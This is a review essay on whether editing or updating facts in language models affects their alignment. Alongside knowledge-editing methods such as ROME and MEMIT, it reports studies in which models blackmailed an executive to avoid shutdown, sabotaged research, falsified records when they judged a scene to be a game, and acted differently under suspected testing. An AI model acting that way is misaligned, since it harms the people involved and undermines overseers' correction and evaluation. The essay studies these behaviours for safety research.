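The essay's central step is that removing information does not remove a goal. A manipulative model that knew nothing about particular species could still tell people that foraging is easy and healthy, or persuade a user who distrusts the government that the authorities eradicated poisonous mushrooms long ago and hid the fact to protect the food industry. The scenario began with the developers' goal of keeping users from finding poisonous mushrooms, but now the model has its own goal of getting users poisoned, and the essay does not explain where this came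 from. If the model has that goal, the conclusion follows almost immediately, and the mushroom example adds little to the argument.

If the model has no such goal, the edit could make a safe model dangerous by removing knowledge it needs. A chatbot that no longer associates the death cap with poison might tell a forager that the one in her basket is fine to eat.

Another objection is that developers may not know which facts to edit to stop a model from deceiving its users when deception is convenient. The facts that help someone find a death cap are much easier to identify. This objection seems to be the essay's strongest point, and it agrees with the view of Barez and colleagues that values emerge from a model's knowledge as a whole. The essay recommends that researchers learn to edit goals and find ways to select edits by their effect on behaviour.

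Finally, the essay speculates that a capable model might notice that an edited fact contradicts the rest of its knowledge and try to undo the edit. Later experiments partly support this. Models can keep a representation of the truth after being trained to state a falsehood, and they can treat accurate news as fabricated because it conflicts with what they learned. None of the experiments described below shows a model trying to reverse an edit.

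So the essay gives good reasons to think that editing facts cannot guarantee alignment. It does not show that facts have no influence on a model's behavior, because its example includes only facts about mushrooms. A model also stores facts about AI systems, including how they usually behave and how its developers want it to behave.

### Teaching a model how it should act

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported a test in which a model worked for an invented company and had access to its email. The model learned that an executive was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Models from several developers sometimes blackmailed him by threatening to expose the affair.

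Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for the cause in Anthropic's own models. Most of the safety training for the Claude 4 models had consisted of ordinary chats, in which the model had no tools such as email. The researchers think that in an unfamiliar scene the model fell back on patterns from its original training data, treating the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continuing it as science fiction often does. In one of their tests, on sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scene was not named Claude.

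If this is right, the problem came partly from what the model had learned about how AIs in stories behave. The researchers tried to change this by training models on new documents. Some discussed Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes in detail the values and behaviour the company intends for its models. Others were fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably. The stories were not specifically about blackmail, and many described only a difficult conversation with a user. With the best large set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Experimental models that recalled the constitution more accurately also tended to do better on the blackmail test.

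Training a model to give advice produced an even larger improvement. In the training conversations, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and the model explained what it thought the user should do and why. About three million tokens of these conversations reduced Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misconduct on three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) from 22% to about zero. Training on roughly ten times as much text, in which the model behaved well in scenes that closely resembled the tests, reduced the rate only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the model's answers in those scenes also discussed its ethical reasons. Of these methods, only the advice training reduced misconduct on separate audits.

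These results are the best evidence that what a model is trained on can improve its behavior. They are much weaker evidence that correcting false facts would do the same. Training on a document that says Claude does not blackmail people helps make that statement true, which is not the case for a document about, say, aspirin. The stories also demonstrated a way of thinking and acting, so the improvement may not have come from the facts in them. And knowledge of the constitution did not ensure that a model followed it, since models gave different answers when the researchers asked what Claude thinks and when they asked "what do you think".

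Anthropic's later assessment of this kind of training is more pessimistic. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues, who found both narrow and broad effects, but it suggests that broad effects are hard to achieve. Models with newer knowledge also still misbehave. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, describe four further failures in leading models acting as autonomous agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

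### Mistakes about the model's own situation

In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 before its release. The model's training data ran only through 2024, and he had not yet connected it to the internet. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* recounts that the model refused to accept that the year was 2025 and accused him of trickery. Once it could search the web, it expressed astonishment and apologised.

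Every model has a training cutoff, so a missing year is not a fault in itself. The problem was that Gemini rejected evidence of the change. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post from the same month, reports that the model frequently treated ordinary use as a test and everything around it as fabricated. Search only partly fixed this. In early 2026, the model's written reasoning still sometimes dismissed accurate search results as satire or part of a simulation, although its final answers were usually reasonable.

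This matters for safety because developers judge a model partly by how it behaves in invented situations. If the model recognises that a situation is invented, its behaviour may not predict what it would do in real use. The usual worry is that it will behave better in the test. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* describes an experiment in which researchers weakened Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representation of being tested, and its measured rate of misalignment rose from 0% to 8%.

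Researchers at Google DeepMind found that believing a situation is artificial can also make a model behave worse. They put Gemini in three kinds of test: the blackmail scene, a guessing game in which it could cheat by opening a file, and 40 office tasks that put pressure on it to act unethically. One office task is to complete a clinic's patient records before an audit, although some of the data do not exist. A separate language model read Gemini's reasoning and recorded what Gemini thought the situation was. Gemini behaved better than usual when it suspected a trap or a safety test, but worse when it thought it was in a puzzle or a simulation. In one case it identified "a classic AI ethics test", manipulated the data anyway, and called the task "an incredibly clever puzzle".

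A test of this kind may therefore overstate or understate how often the model would misbehave outside the test. The study also shows how a mistaken belief might lead to misconduct even when the model has no bad aim. People do things in games that would be wrong elsewhere, and a model that mistakes a real clinic for a game could falsify real records. This is the most direct route from a factual error to misaligned behaviour, but the evidence for it is only a correlation, because the study did not test whether changing Gemini's belief about a scene would change its behaviour.

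Gemini's problem was its disbelief more than the date itself, so teaching it the correct date may not solve it. Another study by Google DeepMind traced the disbelief mainly to *fine-tuning*, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant by showing it example questions and answers. The researchers fine-tuned an early version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 questions from the training set of OLMo 3. The new model was confused about dates when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the confusion did not persist when the answers to the same questions came from OLMo's training set.

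The researchers then isolated the questions that mentioned dates, a small fraction of the total. Gemini's answers to these questions produced the confusion even when all the other answers came from OLMo, and replacing only these answers with OLMo's prevented it. But dropping the date questions from the training data made almost no difference, perhaps because Gemini's other answers encouraged the same habit less directly.

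That last result implies that even a perfect deletion method would have reproduced the problem. If the date questions are the forget set, unlearning as formally defined should produce a model equivalent to one fine-tuned without them, and that model was still confused. Training on better answers did work. This is closer to updating than to deleting, although the researchers changed the training examples rather than the weights of a finished model.

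Barez and colleagues propose removing what a model knows about its own training and deployment. A model with bad aims could use this knowledge to exploit the known biases of the people who rate its answers. It could also behave well during training so that its developers would not change its aims. Without the knowledge, the model might reveal its bad tendencies in tests, and the developers could correct them before release.

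The premise has some support. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of recent research, training on text about how evaluations work made models score as safer on benchmarks. But Gemini shows why removing that knowledge would be difficult. Much of its suspicion came from the scenes themselves. An affair, a strict deadline and a chief executive who is unreachable on a ten-hour flight look like a plot, and a model can recognise a plot without knowing how AI companies test their products. Models also need some knowledge of their situation to work properly. A model that didn't know people would be using it long after its training cutoff would have more reason to doubt a document from this year, so a developer would have to keep that knowledge while removing what the model knows about testing.

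Even then, any bad aim would remain, as the mushroom argument implies. That is less of a problem if the purpose is diagnosis, because the test is meant to expose bad aims.

### Bad advice and broad misconduct

The studies discussed so far concern a model's mistakes about its role or surroundings. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found a stranger connection between mistakes and misalignment when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. The model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They used the term *emergent misalignment* for broad bad conduct that appears after training on a narrow set of bad or wrong answers.

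Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether ordinary wrong answers have the same effect. They generated about 6,000 questions in each of eight fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each question, they had GPT-4o write a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set and asked each copy 44 unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

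The copies trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned in every field, and those trained on correct answers did not. One copy trained only on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when a user asked for ways to make money quickly. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect on average than obviously wrong ones. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so the wrong answers were not just undoing safety training.

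To find out why, the researchers broke the model's internal activity down into about two million features and looked for those that became more active after the bad training. Strengthening one of these, which they interpreted as a "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better. During its original training, a model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker. Someone who gives bad advice every time is more plausibly malicious than unlucky, so a model can fit the bad examples by imitating a malicious speaker, and it then answers other questions in that character too. After the researchers rewarded them for wrong answers, some models that show their reasoning described themselves in such terms, such as having a "bad boy" persona.

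In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in a different model, OLMo 3 7B, using OpenAI's examples. After training on bad career advice, the model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. They also found the effect in Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 14 billion weights, so it is not specific to GPT-4o.

They then estimated how much each example contributed and retrained the model on selected parts of the data. Removing a random fifth of the bad advice barely changed the misalignment rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. As little as 5% of the examples could produce about as much misalignment as the full set. Automatically rating how harmful each answer was identified some of the influential examples but missed others. Screening training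 data for harmful content would therefore give only a rough idea of which wrong answers do most to change a model's character.

A model with outdated facts is not necessarily on its way to becoming malicious. In these experiments, the fine-tuning data consisted entirely of answers that a language model had deliberately made wrong. Pretraining text contains errors scattered among many correct statements, and most of the people who wrote those errors believed them. Wang and colleagues report that when they mixed correct and incorrect answers, the outcome depended on the share of incorrect ones. Training on human-written material caused broad misalignment only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the training left it slightly incoherent. After fine-tuning on insecure code, training on just 200 good examples was enough to suppress the misalignment completely.

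### Training a model against its own beliefs

Bad advice is both false and harmful, so the OpenAI experiments leave it unclear which property causes the damage. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, separated the two by using harmless falsehoods. They had a model write wrong answers to questions about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. The model then rewrote each answer three times, making it more wrong each time. A second language model rated every version for wrongness from 1 to 10, and the researchers sorted the answers into five levels.

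For a question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, example answers are Madrid at the lowest level, London at the middle level, and afloat in the Gulf of Mexico at the highest. The Gulf of Mexico answer is clearly more wrong than the others, but it's hard to see why London is more wrong than Madrid, so the intermediate levels are somewhat rough.

The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, on each level and on correct answers, then tested them on unrelated questions, including the kind Betley and colleagues had used. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% at the lowest level to over 60% at the highest. The pattern was the same in the other three subjects. The models kept most of their general abilities, so the training had not simply broken them.

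Before any of this training, the researchers measured the model's belief in each kind of wrong answer by offering it alongside the correct one and recording the probability the model assigned to each. The lower the probability it assigned to the wrong answers, the more misaligned it became after training on them. On the Betley questions, this correlation was stronger than 0.8 in all four subjects, on a scale where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

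After training, the models answered open questions incorrectly but still preferred the correct answers in multiple-choice tests. They had become dishonest in the sense defined earlier, because they stated what they did not believe. The researchers suspect that this inconsistency is what spreads. A model that has learned to contradict its own knowledge may have learned something general about the kind of speaker it is. Consistent with this, the models' internal activity shifted most along directions that the researchers associate with dishonesty, overconfidence and manipulative scheming.

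The finding is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's result that training on subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than training on obvious ones. The scoring may explain part of the discrepancy, because models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd or satirical answers, which Wang and colleagues classed as incoherent rather than misaligned. Subtly bad advice about health or money may also be more harmful than absurd advice, whereas a wrong sum is harmless whether the error is subtle or obvious.

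#### One false fact at a time

No developer would fine-tune a product on thousands of nonsensical sums. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues therefore tried something closer to a knowledge update, in which only one fact changes. They began with 20 facts and kept the 12 that Qwen3.6-27B already clearly believed. For each one they wrote 120 questions that touched on it in different ways. For Brexit, these included a request for a school newsletter article about the 2016 referendum and a Londoner's request for a weekend plan in Paris. They then produced three sets of answers:

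- **True:** the answers relied on the real outcome, in which Britain voted to leave the European Union.
- **Instructed-false:** the model that wrote the answers had orders to answer incorrectly, on the basis that Remain had won by 52% to 48%, and never to admit that this was false.
- **Immersive-false:** the model that wrote the answers had a description of a world in which Remain had won, with the consequences that followed, and an assurance that it knew this to be true.

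The researchers removed these orders and descriptions before training, so the new models saw only questions and answers. To measure belief, they used a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity and scores how true the model takes a statement to be. They calculated what they call the surviving belief in the true fact:

Surviving belief = ( mean score of true statements − mean score of false statements ) / standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts

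A large positive number means the model still represents the truth as true, regardless of its answers, and a negative number means it now represents the falsehood as true.

All the models trained on instructed-false answers stated the false fact, but some misbehaved more than others. Models that retained more belief in the truth were more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96 on the Betley questions and 0.77 on a set from the UK's AI Security Institute. The exception was the model trained on a falsehood about Pluto, which misbehaved more than its remaining belief in the truth predicted. Models trained on the true answers misbehaved at the base rate.

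The same falsehoods led to less misalignment when they were part of a coherent story. The immersive-false models were less misaligned than the instructed-false ones for all 12 facts on the Betley questions, and for 11 of the 12 on the institute's. The difference was large for Pluto and almost nothing for some others. Most of the immersive-false models had come to believe the falsehood, so they were mistaken rather than dishonest when they stated it. These mistaken models behaved better than the models that had kept the truth and learned to contradict it.

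Belief can't be the whole explanation, because immersive-false models misbehaved less than instructed-false models even when the same amount of belief survived in both. Something else about the answers must matter. The instructed-false answers came from a model told to deceive, and they may carry traces of that. The researchers found no obvious traces, though subtler ones could remain. A classifier that counts words told the two kinds of answer apart with 89% accuracy on facts it had seen, but only 60% on a new fact, where guessing would give 50%. The study also covers only 12 facts, two model families and one training method, which adds a small set of adjustable weights to the model and leaves the original ones unchanged.

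Screening the training data would not have given much warning. A standard safety filter flagged at most about 2% of the answers in any false-fact set, compared with 76% in a set of bad medical advice and 97% in a set of risky financial advice.

#### What this implies for true updates

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues present their results as a warning about knowledge editing. They argue that if a model does not believe a new fact, the update is no different to the model from a falsehood, whether or not the fact is true. A developer who trains a model on a changed guideline, and checks only that it recites the new version, might be teaching it to assert what it still represents as false.

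The argument is plausible, but the experiments do not test it. Every implanted fact that contradicted the model's beliefs was false, and every true fact was one the model already believed. A test would need a true fact that the model disbelieves. Events from after the model's training cutoff, which are the facts developers most often need to add, would have come close. The researchers excluded them because the model had never learned about them and so had no belief in the truth to overturn. They name such events as a subject for future work.

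True updates differ from the implanted falsehoods in ways that should make them safer. If the facts are dated, a model can believe both that doctors recommended aspirin for children in 1975 and that they advise against it now. A true change also fits with its causes and consequences, which a developer can include in the training text. Such text resembles the immersive stories more than the bare assertions. Similarly, Kutasov and colleagues found that models learned the contents of the constitution better from documents than from questions and answers. They suggest that the question-and-answer format may teach a model that its assistant character makes things up on that topic. How deeply a model believes an implanted fact varies considerably with the method used to implant it.

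Gemini's trouble with dates is a reason for caution, because the model did not accept true information despite having every opportunity to do so. A model may have no stored belief about a particular event in 2026 and still treat any report from that year as fiction. Training it to state the event as fact could produce the same inconsistency as training another model to state that Britain never left the European Union.

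An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would take facts that changed after a model's training cutoff, then teach some copies of the model only the new answers and others the new answers with the date and reason for each change. They would then measure what the copies believe and how they behave on unrelated questions. The experiment could be small, since Villegas-Suarez and colleagues needed only 120 questions for each fact.

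## How well can facts stored in a model be updated?

In May 2025, Friedrich Merz replaced Olaf Scholz as chancellor of Germany. A model whose training data end before then will name Scholz when asked who the chancellor is, and its developer may want to change that answer without retraining the model. Current methods can nearly always make a model give a new answer to a particular question. It is much harder to make the model use the new fact wherever it is relevant while leaving the rest of its knowledge intact.

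### Writing a fact into one layer

Many editing methods locate where a model recalls a fact, then change the weights there. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which several later methods build on.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" (Meng et al., 2022) tested where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. The researchers gave the model unfinished sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its internal activity. They then ran each sentence again with random noise added to the subject's name, which made the correct answer less likely, and restored the original activity in one place at a time to measure how much of the lost probability returned. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activity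 in a single place, a middle layer at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. The MLP layers accounted for most of this effect.

ROME therefore treats part of an MLP layer as a memory. The model turns the subject's name into a list of numbers called a key, *k*. The layer multiplies the key by a matrix of weights, *W*, to get a second list called a value, which carries what the model recalls about the subject. An edit has to make the layer return a new value *v* for the key *k*, while changing what it returns for other keys as little as possible. The solution is

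W′ = W + L (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where L = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

- *W* is the matrix before the edit and *W′* is the matrix after it.
- *Wk* is the value the layer used to return for this subject, so *v* − *Wk* is the correction it needs.
- *C* is the covariance of the stored keys, a matrix that records which directions those keys tend to point in. Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia text. Multiplying by its inverse, *C*⁻¹, steers the change away from the directions that stored keys use most.
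- *L* is the correction, scaled so that the edited layer returns exactly *v* for the key *k*.
- The symbol ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. Multiplying the column *L* by the row (*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ gives a matrix whose rows are all multiples of one another, which is what "rank-one" means.

ROME finds *k* by averaging the key over several short texts that end with the subject's name. It finds *v* by searching for a value that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing how the model represents the kind of thing the subject is.

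Real keys contain thousands of numbers, but an example with two shows how an edit can change other facts. Let *W* and *C* both be the identity matrix, so the layer returns every key unchanged. The subject's key is (1, 0) and the new value is (0, 1). Then *L* is (−1, 1), and *W′* has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). The edited layer returns (0, 1) for the key (1, 0), so the edit succeeds. But for a related subject with the key (0.6, 0.8), the layer now returns (0, 1.4) instead of (0.6, 0.8). If the first key stood for Germany and the second for Austria, the model might now name the wrong Austrian chancellor. The layer still returns the same value as before for any key perpendicular to the first, such as (0, 1).

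A different *C* can protect the related subject but disturb other knowledge. Suppose many stored keys point in the direction (0.6, 0.8), so *C* gives this direction ten times the weight of the perpendicular one. The related key now returns about (0.51, 0.89), much closer to its original value. But the key (0, 1), which the first edit did not change, now returns about (0.64, 0.36). In this case the formula protects knowledge the model uses often by disturbing knowledge it uses less.

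Later methods extend this approach. MEMIT writes thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. *Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that AlphaEdit restricts the change to the *null space*, the directions not used by the knowledge to be preserved. In the two-number example, an edit to the key (1, 0) would do no damage if all the other keys were multiples of (0, 1).

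### Other ways to change a fact

Developers can also fine-tune a model on questions and answers that state the new fact, usually mixed with unrelated examples to limit accidental forgetting. They don't need to know where the model stores the fact, but they have less control over what else changes.

*Synthetic document fine-tuning* imitates how the model first learned its facts. Another language model writes thousands of varied documents that take the new fact for granted, and the developer trains the model on them. If the new fact is that Merz is the German chancellor, the documents might include news reports of his meetings, encyclopedia entries and a school quiz. Anthropic used similar training to teach its models about their constitution.

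A third option is to leave the original weights unchanged and store new facts in a separate memory. GRACE keeps many small memories, each of which applies only to questions close to the one it was made for. WISE puts all the new facts into one or a few larger memories. In a study of conflicts between editing and unlearning, Zhang and colleagues found that GRACE did best on the edited questions but worst when they were reworded. For example, it might store that Donald Trump won the 2024 US presidential election but fail to complete the sentence "The winner of the 2024 U.S. presidential election is". WISE scored little better than the unedited model on the new facts. The researchers' own system groups related facts in the same memory and uses a trained classifier to decide when to consult it.

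### Testing an edit

An edit has to do more than change the answer to one question. The change of chancellor shows what researchers test for:

| Test | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the edit hold? | Who is the chancellor of Germany? | Merz |
| Does it survive rewording? | Who leads the German government? | Merz |
| Does it reach the consequences? | Which party does the German chancellor belong to? | The Christian Democrats |
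| Does it work in reverse? | What office does Friedrich Merz hold? | Chancellor of Germany |
| Does it spare other facts? | Who is the chancellor of Austria? | The same answer as before |
| Does it spare the past? | Who was the chancellor of Germany in 2023? | Scholz |

The first two tests are usually called *efficacy* and *generality*, and tests of whether an edit leaves other facts unchanged measure *locality*. Many editing methods use triples of subject, relation and object that have no date, so an edit that replaces Scholz with Merz as German chancellor may also make the model answer "Merz" when asked who was chancellor in 2023.

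Meng and colleagues built a set of 21,919 false facts, called CounterFact, to test edits. They used ROME to insert 7,500 of them, one at a time. ROME made the new answer more probable than the old one in every case for the original wording and in 96.4% of cases for rewordings. To check whether the edits affected other facts, they asked about similar subjects for which the old answer was still right. The unedited GPT-2 XL preferred the right answer to the newly planted one in 78.1% of these cases, and the edited model did so in 75.4%. Ordinary fine-tuning planted the new answer just as reliably, but the fine-tuned model preferred the right answer for similar subjects in only 40.4% of cases.

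These scores overstate how well updates work because they compare only two answers. A model passes if it assigns Merz a higher probability than Scholz, even if it assigns Angela Merkel a higher probability than either.

The scores also don't measure how well a model handles the consequences of an edit, and ROME did less well there. After an edit that made the physicist Pierre Curie a medical researcher, the model wrote that he had worked with the surgeon Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine. These statements fit the new fact, but the model made them up. ROME's edits work in only one direction, so the developer has to make a second edit for the reverse statement.

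### What else should change?

To test an edit's consequences, we have to know what they are, but a single edit often doesn't determine them. When Merz became chancellor, Lars Klingbeil became finance minister, but Boris Pistorius remained defence minister. A model can't infer from the statement "Merz is the chancellor" that one minister changed and the other stayed. A sensible reader would become less sure who held either post until they learned more.

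Philosophers use the term *belief revision* for the problem of how someone who learns a new fact should change the rest of their beliefs. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) describe 12 open problems that arise when researchers ask the same question about language models. For example, a model might learn that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. This fact alone does not settle whether they are both American, both Canadian, or both from a third country. The right conclusion also depends on what the model already believes, so two models could reasonably draw different conclusions from the same edit.

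Another problem is that a typical edit gives the model only a sentence, such as "The Space Needle is in London", with no source or evidence. A person who read that sentence would consider where the claim came from. Developers want a model to accept their corrections and to reject false claims from untrustworthy users, but the model can't distinguish the two from the sentence alone. It's also unclear whose beliefs the edit changes, since it might affect what the model writes as one character but not as another.

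Degrees of belief also complicate updating. The updated Cochrane conclusion on antibiotics for children, for example, was only that the drugs may help. A model can express this uncertainty in words, by writing "may", or in the probabilities it assigns to different answers. Editing one does not necessarily change the other.

Hase and colleagues measured how far edited models fall short of ideal reasoning by creating a simplified world where they could calculate the right answer. They generated sentences about people and places using rules they had chosen. For example, a person who studied at an architecture school was likely, but not certain, to be an architect. They trained a language model from scratch on these sentences and fitted a Bayesian model, which updates probabilities by the laws of probability, to the same data. If an edit changed someone's school to an architecture school, the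 Bayesian model raised the probability that the person was an architect by exactly the right amount. The edited language model's probabilities consistently differed from the Bayesian model's.

Hase and colleagues also criticise the usual tests because their edits replace true facts with false ones. Earlier work found that planting a falsehood in a model is easier than correcting a mistake. If that is right, high scores on the CounterFact benchmark probably overstate how well these methods correct outdated or false facts, as safety uses require.

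### Thousands of edits

Keeping a model current requires changing many facts. Jung, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *CoME*, made 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. They also tested whether edits work better when the old fact is removed, since the old and new facts can both remain in the weights after an edit and interfere with each other.

CoME adds a deletion step to existing editing methods. It calculates the internal change that would teach the model the new answer and the change that would teach it the old one. It leaves alone the part that the two changes share, which the researchers assume carries general language ability. It then subtracts a fraction of the rest of the old answer's change, but only where that remainder is largest. The table shows the results for GPT-J and includes PMET, a later relative of MEMIT. As before, each score is the percentage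 of cases in which the model preferred the right one of two answers.

| Method | Edit holds | Survives rewording | Spares similar facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| MEMIT with CoME | 99.4 | 91.1 | 73.2 |
| PMET | 99.5 | 92.8 | 71.4 |
| PMET with CoME | 99.8 | 95.3 | 70.3 |

Removing the old facts made the new ones somewhat more robust to rewording but did slightly more damage to similar facts. On Llama 3, a newer model, adding CoME to MEMIT left the overall score unchanged, and adding it to PMET raised the score from 81.1 to 82.3. These gains are modest, but leftover old facts may still be harmful. The test uses only short prompts and compares only two answers, so it could miss an old fact that returns in a long conversation or a different question format. Jung and colleagues also acknowledge that it may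 be undesirable to remove old facts that were once true, as with Scholz in 2023.

ROME was almost perfect after one edit but did no better than a coin toss after 10,000. By then, the text the model generated about the edited subjects also had almost nothing in common with reference texts. ROME can fail after far fewer edits. Li and colleagues used editing methods to teach Llama 2 7B to answer "I don't know" to 40 factual questions, then compared its answers to other questions with the correct ones. On a scale where 1 means an answer contains every word of the correct one, the model scored 0.04 on those other questions after editing with ROME, 0.69 with AlphaEdit and 0.82 with GRACE. But with GRACE, it still scored 0.65 on the questions it was supposed to refuse.

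Even methods designed for large batches of edits do considerable damage. MEMIT lowered GPT-J's score on similar facts by about 10 percentage points and Llama 3's by 28, from 87.6 to 59.6. Jung and colleagues found that these scores begin to drop sharply once the number of edits passes a threshold.

### Changes that spread too far or not far enough

Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *KnowledgeSmith*, compared editing with unlearning as ways to update a fact. They describe both as the same optimisation problem, in which a method tries to minimise

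error on questions whose answers should change + λ₁ × drift on questions whose answers should not + λ₂ × size of the change to the weights

Here λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights on the second and third terms. In these experiments, the unlearning method also redirected the model to the new fact, so the comparison is between two ways of updating, not between updating and pure deletion.

The researchers arranged facts from economics, physics, history and biology in hierarchies that ran from broad concepts to specific cases. They applied AlphaEdit and an unlearning method called ReLearn to 13 models with between 1 billion and 123 billion weights, using from 1 to 10,000 training examples. They then tested the models with multiple-choice questions, and also with open-ended ones that GPT-4o graded. The open-ended answers failed in these ways:

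| Failure | Editing | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| The old fact remained | 20% | 35% |
| The change spread to facts that should have stayed the same | 35% | 15% |
| The model contradicted itself | 30% | 12% |
| Performance on unrelated tasks fell | 18% | 10% |
| The model followed instructions less well | 22% | 18% |
| The model invented more | 5% | 4% |

Editing tended to change too much and unlearning too little. Luo and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether the effects of an edit spread more from broad or specific concepts, so developers could not use the result to decide which edits are riskier.

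Adding more training examples did not always help. Performance on direct questions levelled off or fell as the number of examples grew, while answers to reversed questions still reflected the old fact. For example, a model might name Merz as chancellor but still describe Scholz as holding the office. Facts about history were the hardest to update, and in some cases they barely changed even with many examples.

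The multiple-choice results are also weaker than they look, because each question had four options and guessing gives 25%. Editing reached 50–60% on updated facts in economics, its best subject, while unlearning stayed at or below 30%. In a separate comparison on Llama 3 8B, Luo and colleagues conclude that editing learns well from little data because it scored 25% after 10 examples, compared with 16.7% for fine-tuning and unlearning. But a score equal to chance does not show that the model had learned the new facts. Editing may have weakened the old ones, since a model that still holds an old fact would score below chance.

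### Popular facts and collateral damage

Some facts are riskier to update than others. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a network of 432,562 facts, checked against the public database Wikidata. Two facts are neighbours if they share a person, place or thing. They call a fact popular if many other facts in the network point to its answer. A fact whose answer is "France" would be popular, unlike one whose answer is a small village.

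They fine-tuned four recent open models, with between 2 billion and 31 billion weights, on false replacements for chosen facts, such as Lyon for Paris as the capital of France. For each replacement they used 150 questions about the new fact and 500 about other things. They then looked at facts between one and five steps away in the network and calculated

flip rate = facts that became wrong ÷ facts that the model had right before the update

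In all four models, popular facts were more likely to flip than rare ones, even when the updated fact was itself rare. Updating a popular fact also tended to do more damage than updating a rare one, though this pattern was clear only in Qwen3.5-9B. The researchers suggest that a popular fact shares its retrieval pathways with many others, so changing it disturbs them too. Pairs with similar names, such as Apple Inc. and Apple Corps, flipped more often, but they made up less than 1% of the total and so explain little of the damage.

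The overall level of damage is more worrying than the difference between popular and rare facts. Across about 139,000 comparisons in the four models, the published figures imply a flip rate of about 36%. In a set of runs on Qwen3.5-9B, the rate was 94% for facts one step away and 75% for facts five steps away. Training the same model on 100 CounterFact updates at once made it lose about 90% of the facts it had known in a test set that shared no people, places or things with the updates. This looks more like general damage from the training than errors spreading from one fact to the next, although the researchers did check for general collapse with a set of unrelated questions. The damage also varied widely, and Gemma 4 31B lost only 9% of the facts tested after training on a different set of 100 updates.

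PopAnchor tries to limit how much knowledge a model loses when it is updated, by penalising it during training if its answers to a small set of popular questions change. In Qwen3.5-9B, it reduced the loss from about 90% to 72% for the 100 CounterFact updates, and from about 90% to 41% for the other set of updates. Anchoring popular facts worked better than anchoring random or rare ones, but a model that loses 41% of what it knew is still unusable.

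These results come from fine-tuning, and methods such as AlphaEdit might do less damage. The results are also partly reassuring, because the facts that most need a separate update are probably obscure, and changing obscure facts tends to do less damage. But popular facts related to the changed ones are still the most vulnerable to damage, and people are likely to ask about them more often.

### Does the model believe the new fact?

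A model might pass all these tests and still represent the old fact as true. This matters because models trained to state what they did not believe tended to misbehave more widely in experiments by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) proposed a measure called *belief depth*, based on whether a model uses an implanted fact in related tasks, defends it when challenged and represents it internally the way it represents true statements.

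The researchers implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. These included events from after the model's training cutoff, false versions of earlier events, subtle technical errors, and obvious absurdities such as gravity following an inverse cube law. For each fact, they compared a persuasive prompt, AlphaEdit, and synthetic document fine-tuning, which used 40,000 invented documents.

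The tests resembled real use more closely than CounterFact does. For the implanted claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the correct figure is 350°F), the model had to write code for a smart oven, discuss safety in commercial kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The researchers also told models that someone had just trained them on something false and asked for their real opinion. In another test, a second model argued against the implanted claim over four turns.

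AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often implanting one aspect of a fact without the rest. Its task was harder than usual because the researchers had to break a description of several paragraphs into single-sentence edits, but real changes, such as a new treatment guideline, are also seldom one sentence long. Prompting worked well in the practical tasks but often failed when a user or another model challenged the fact.

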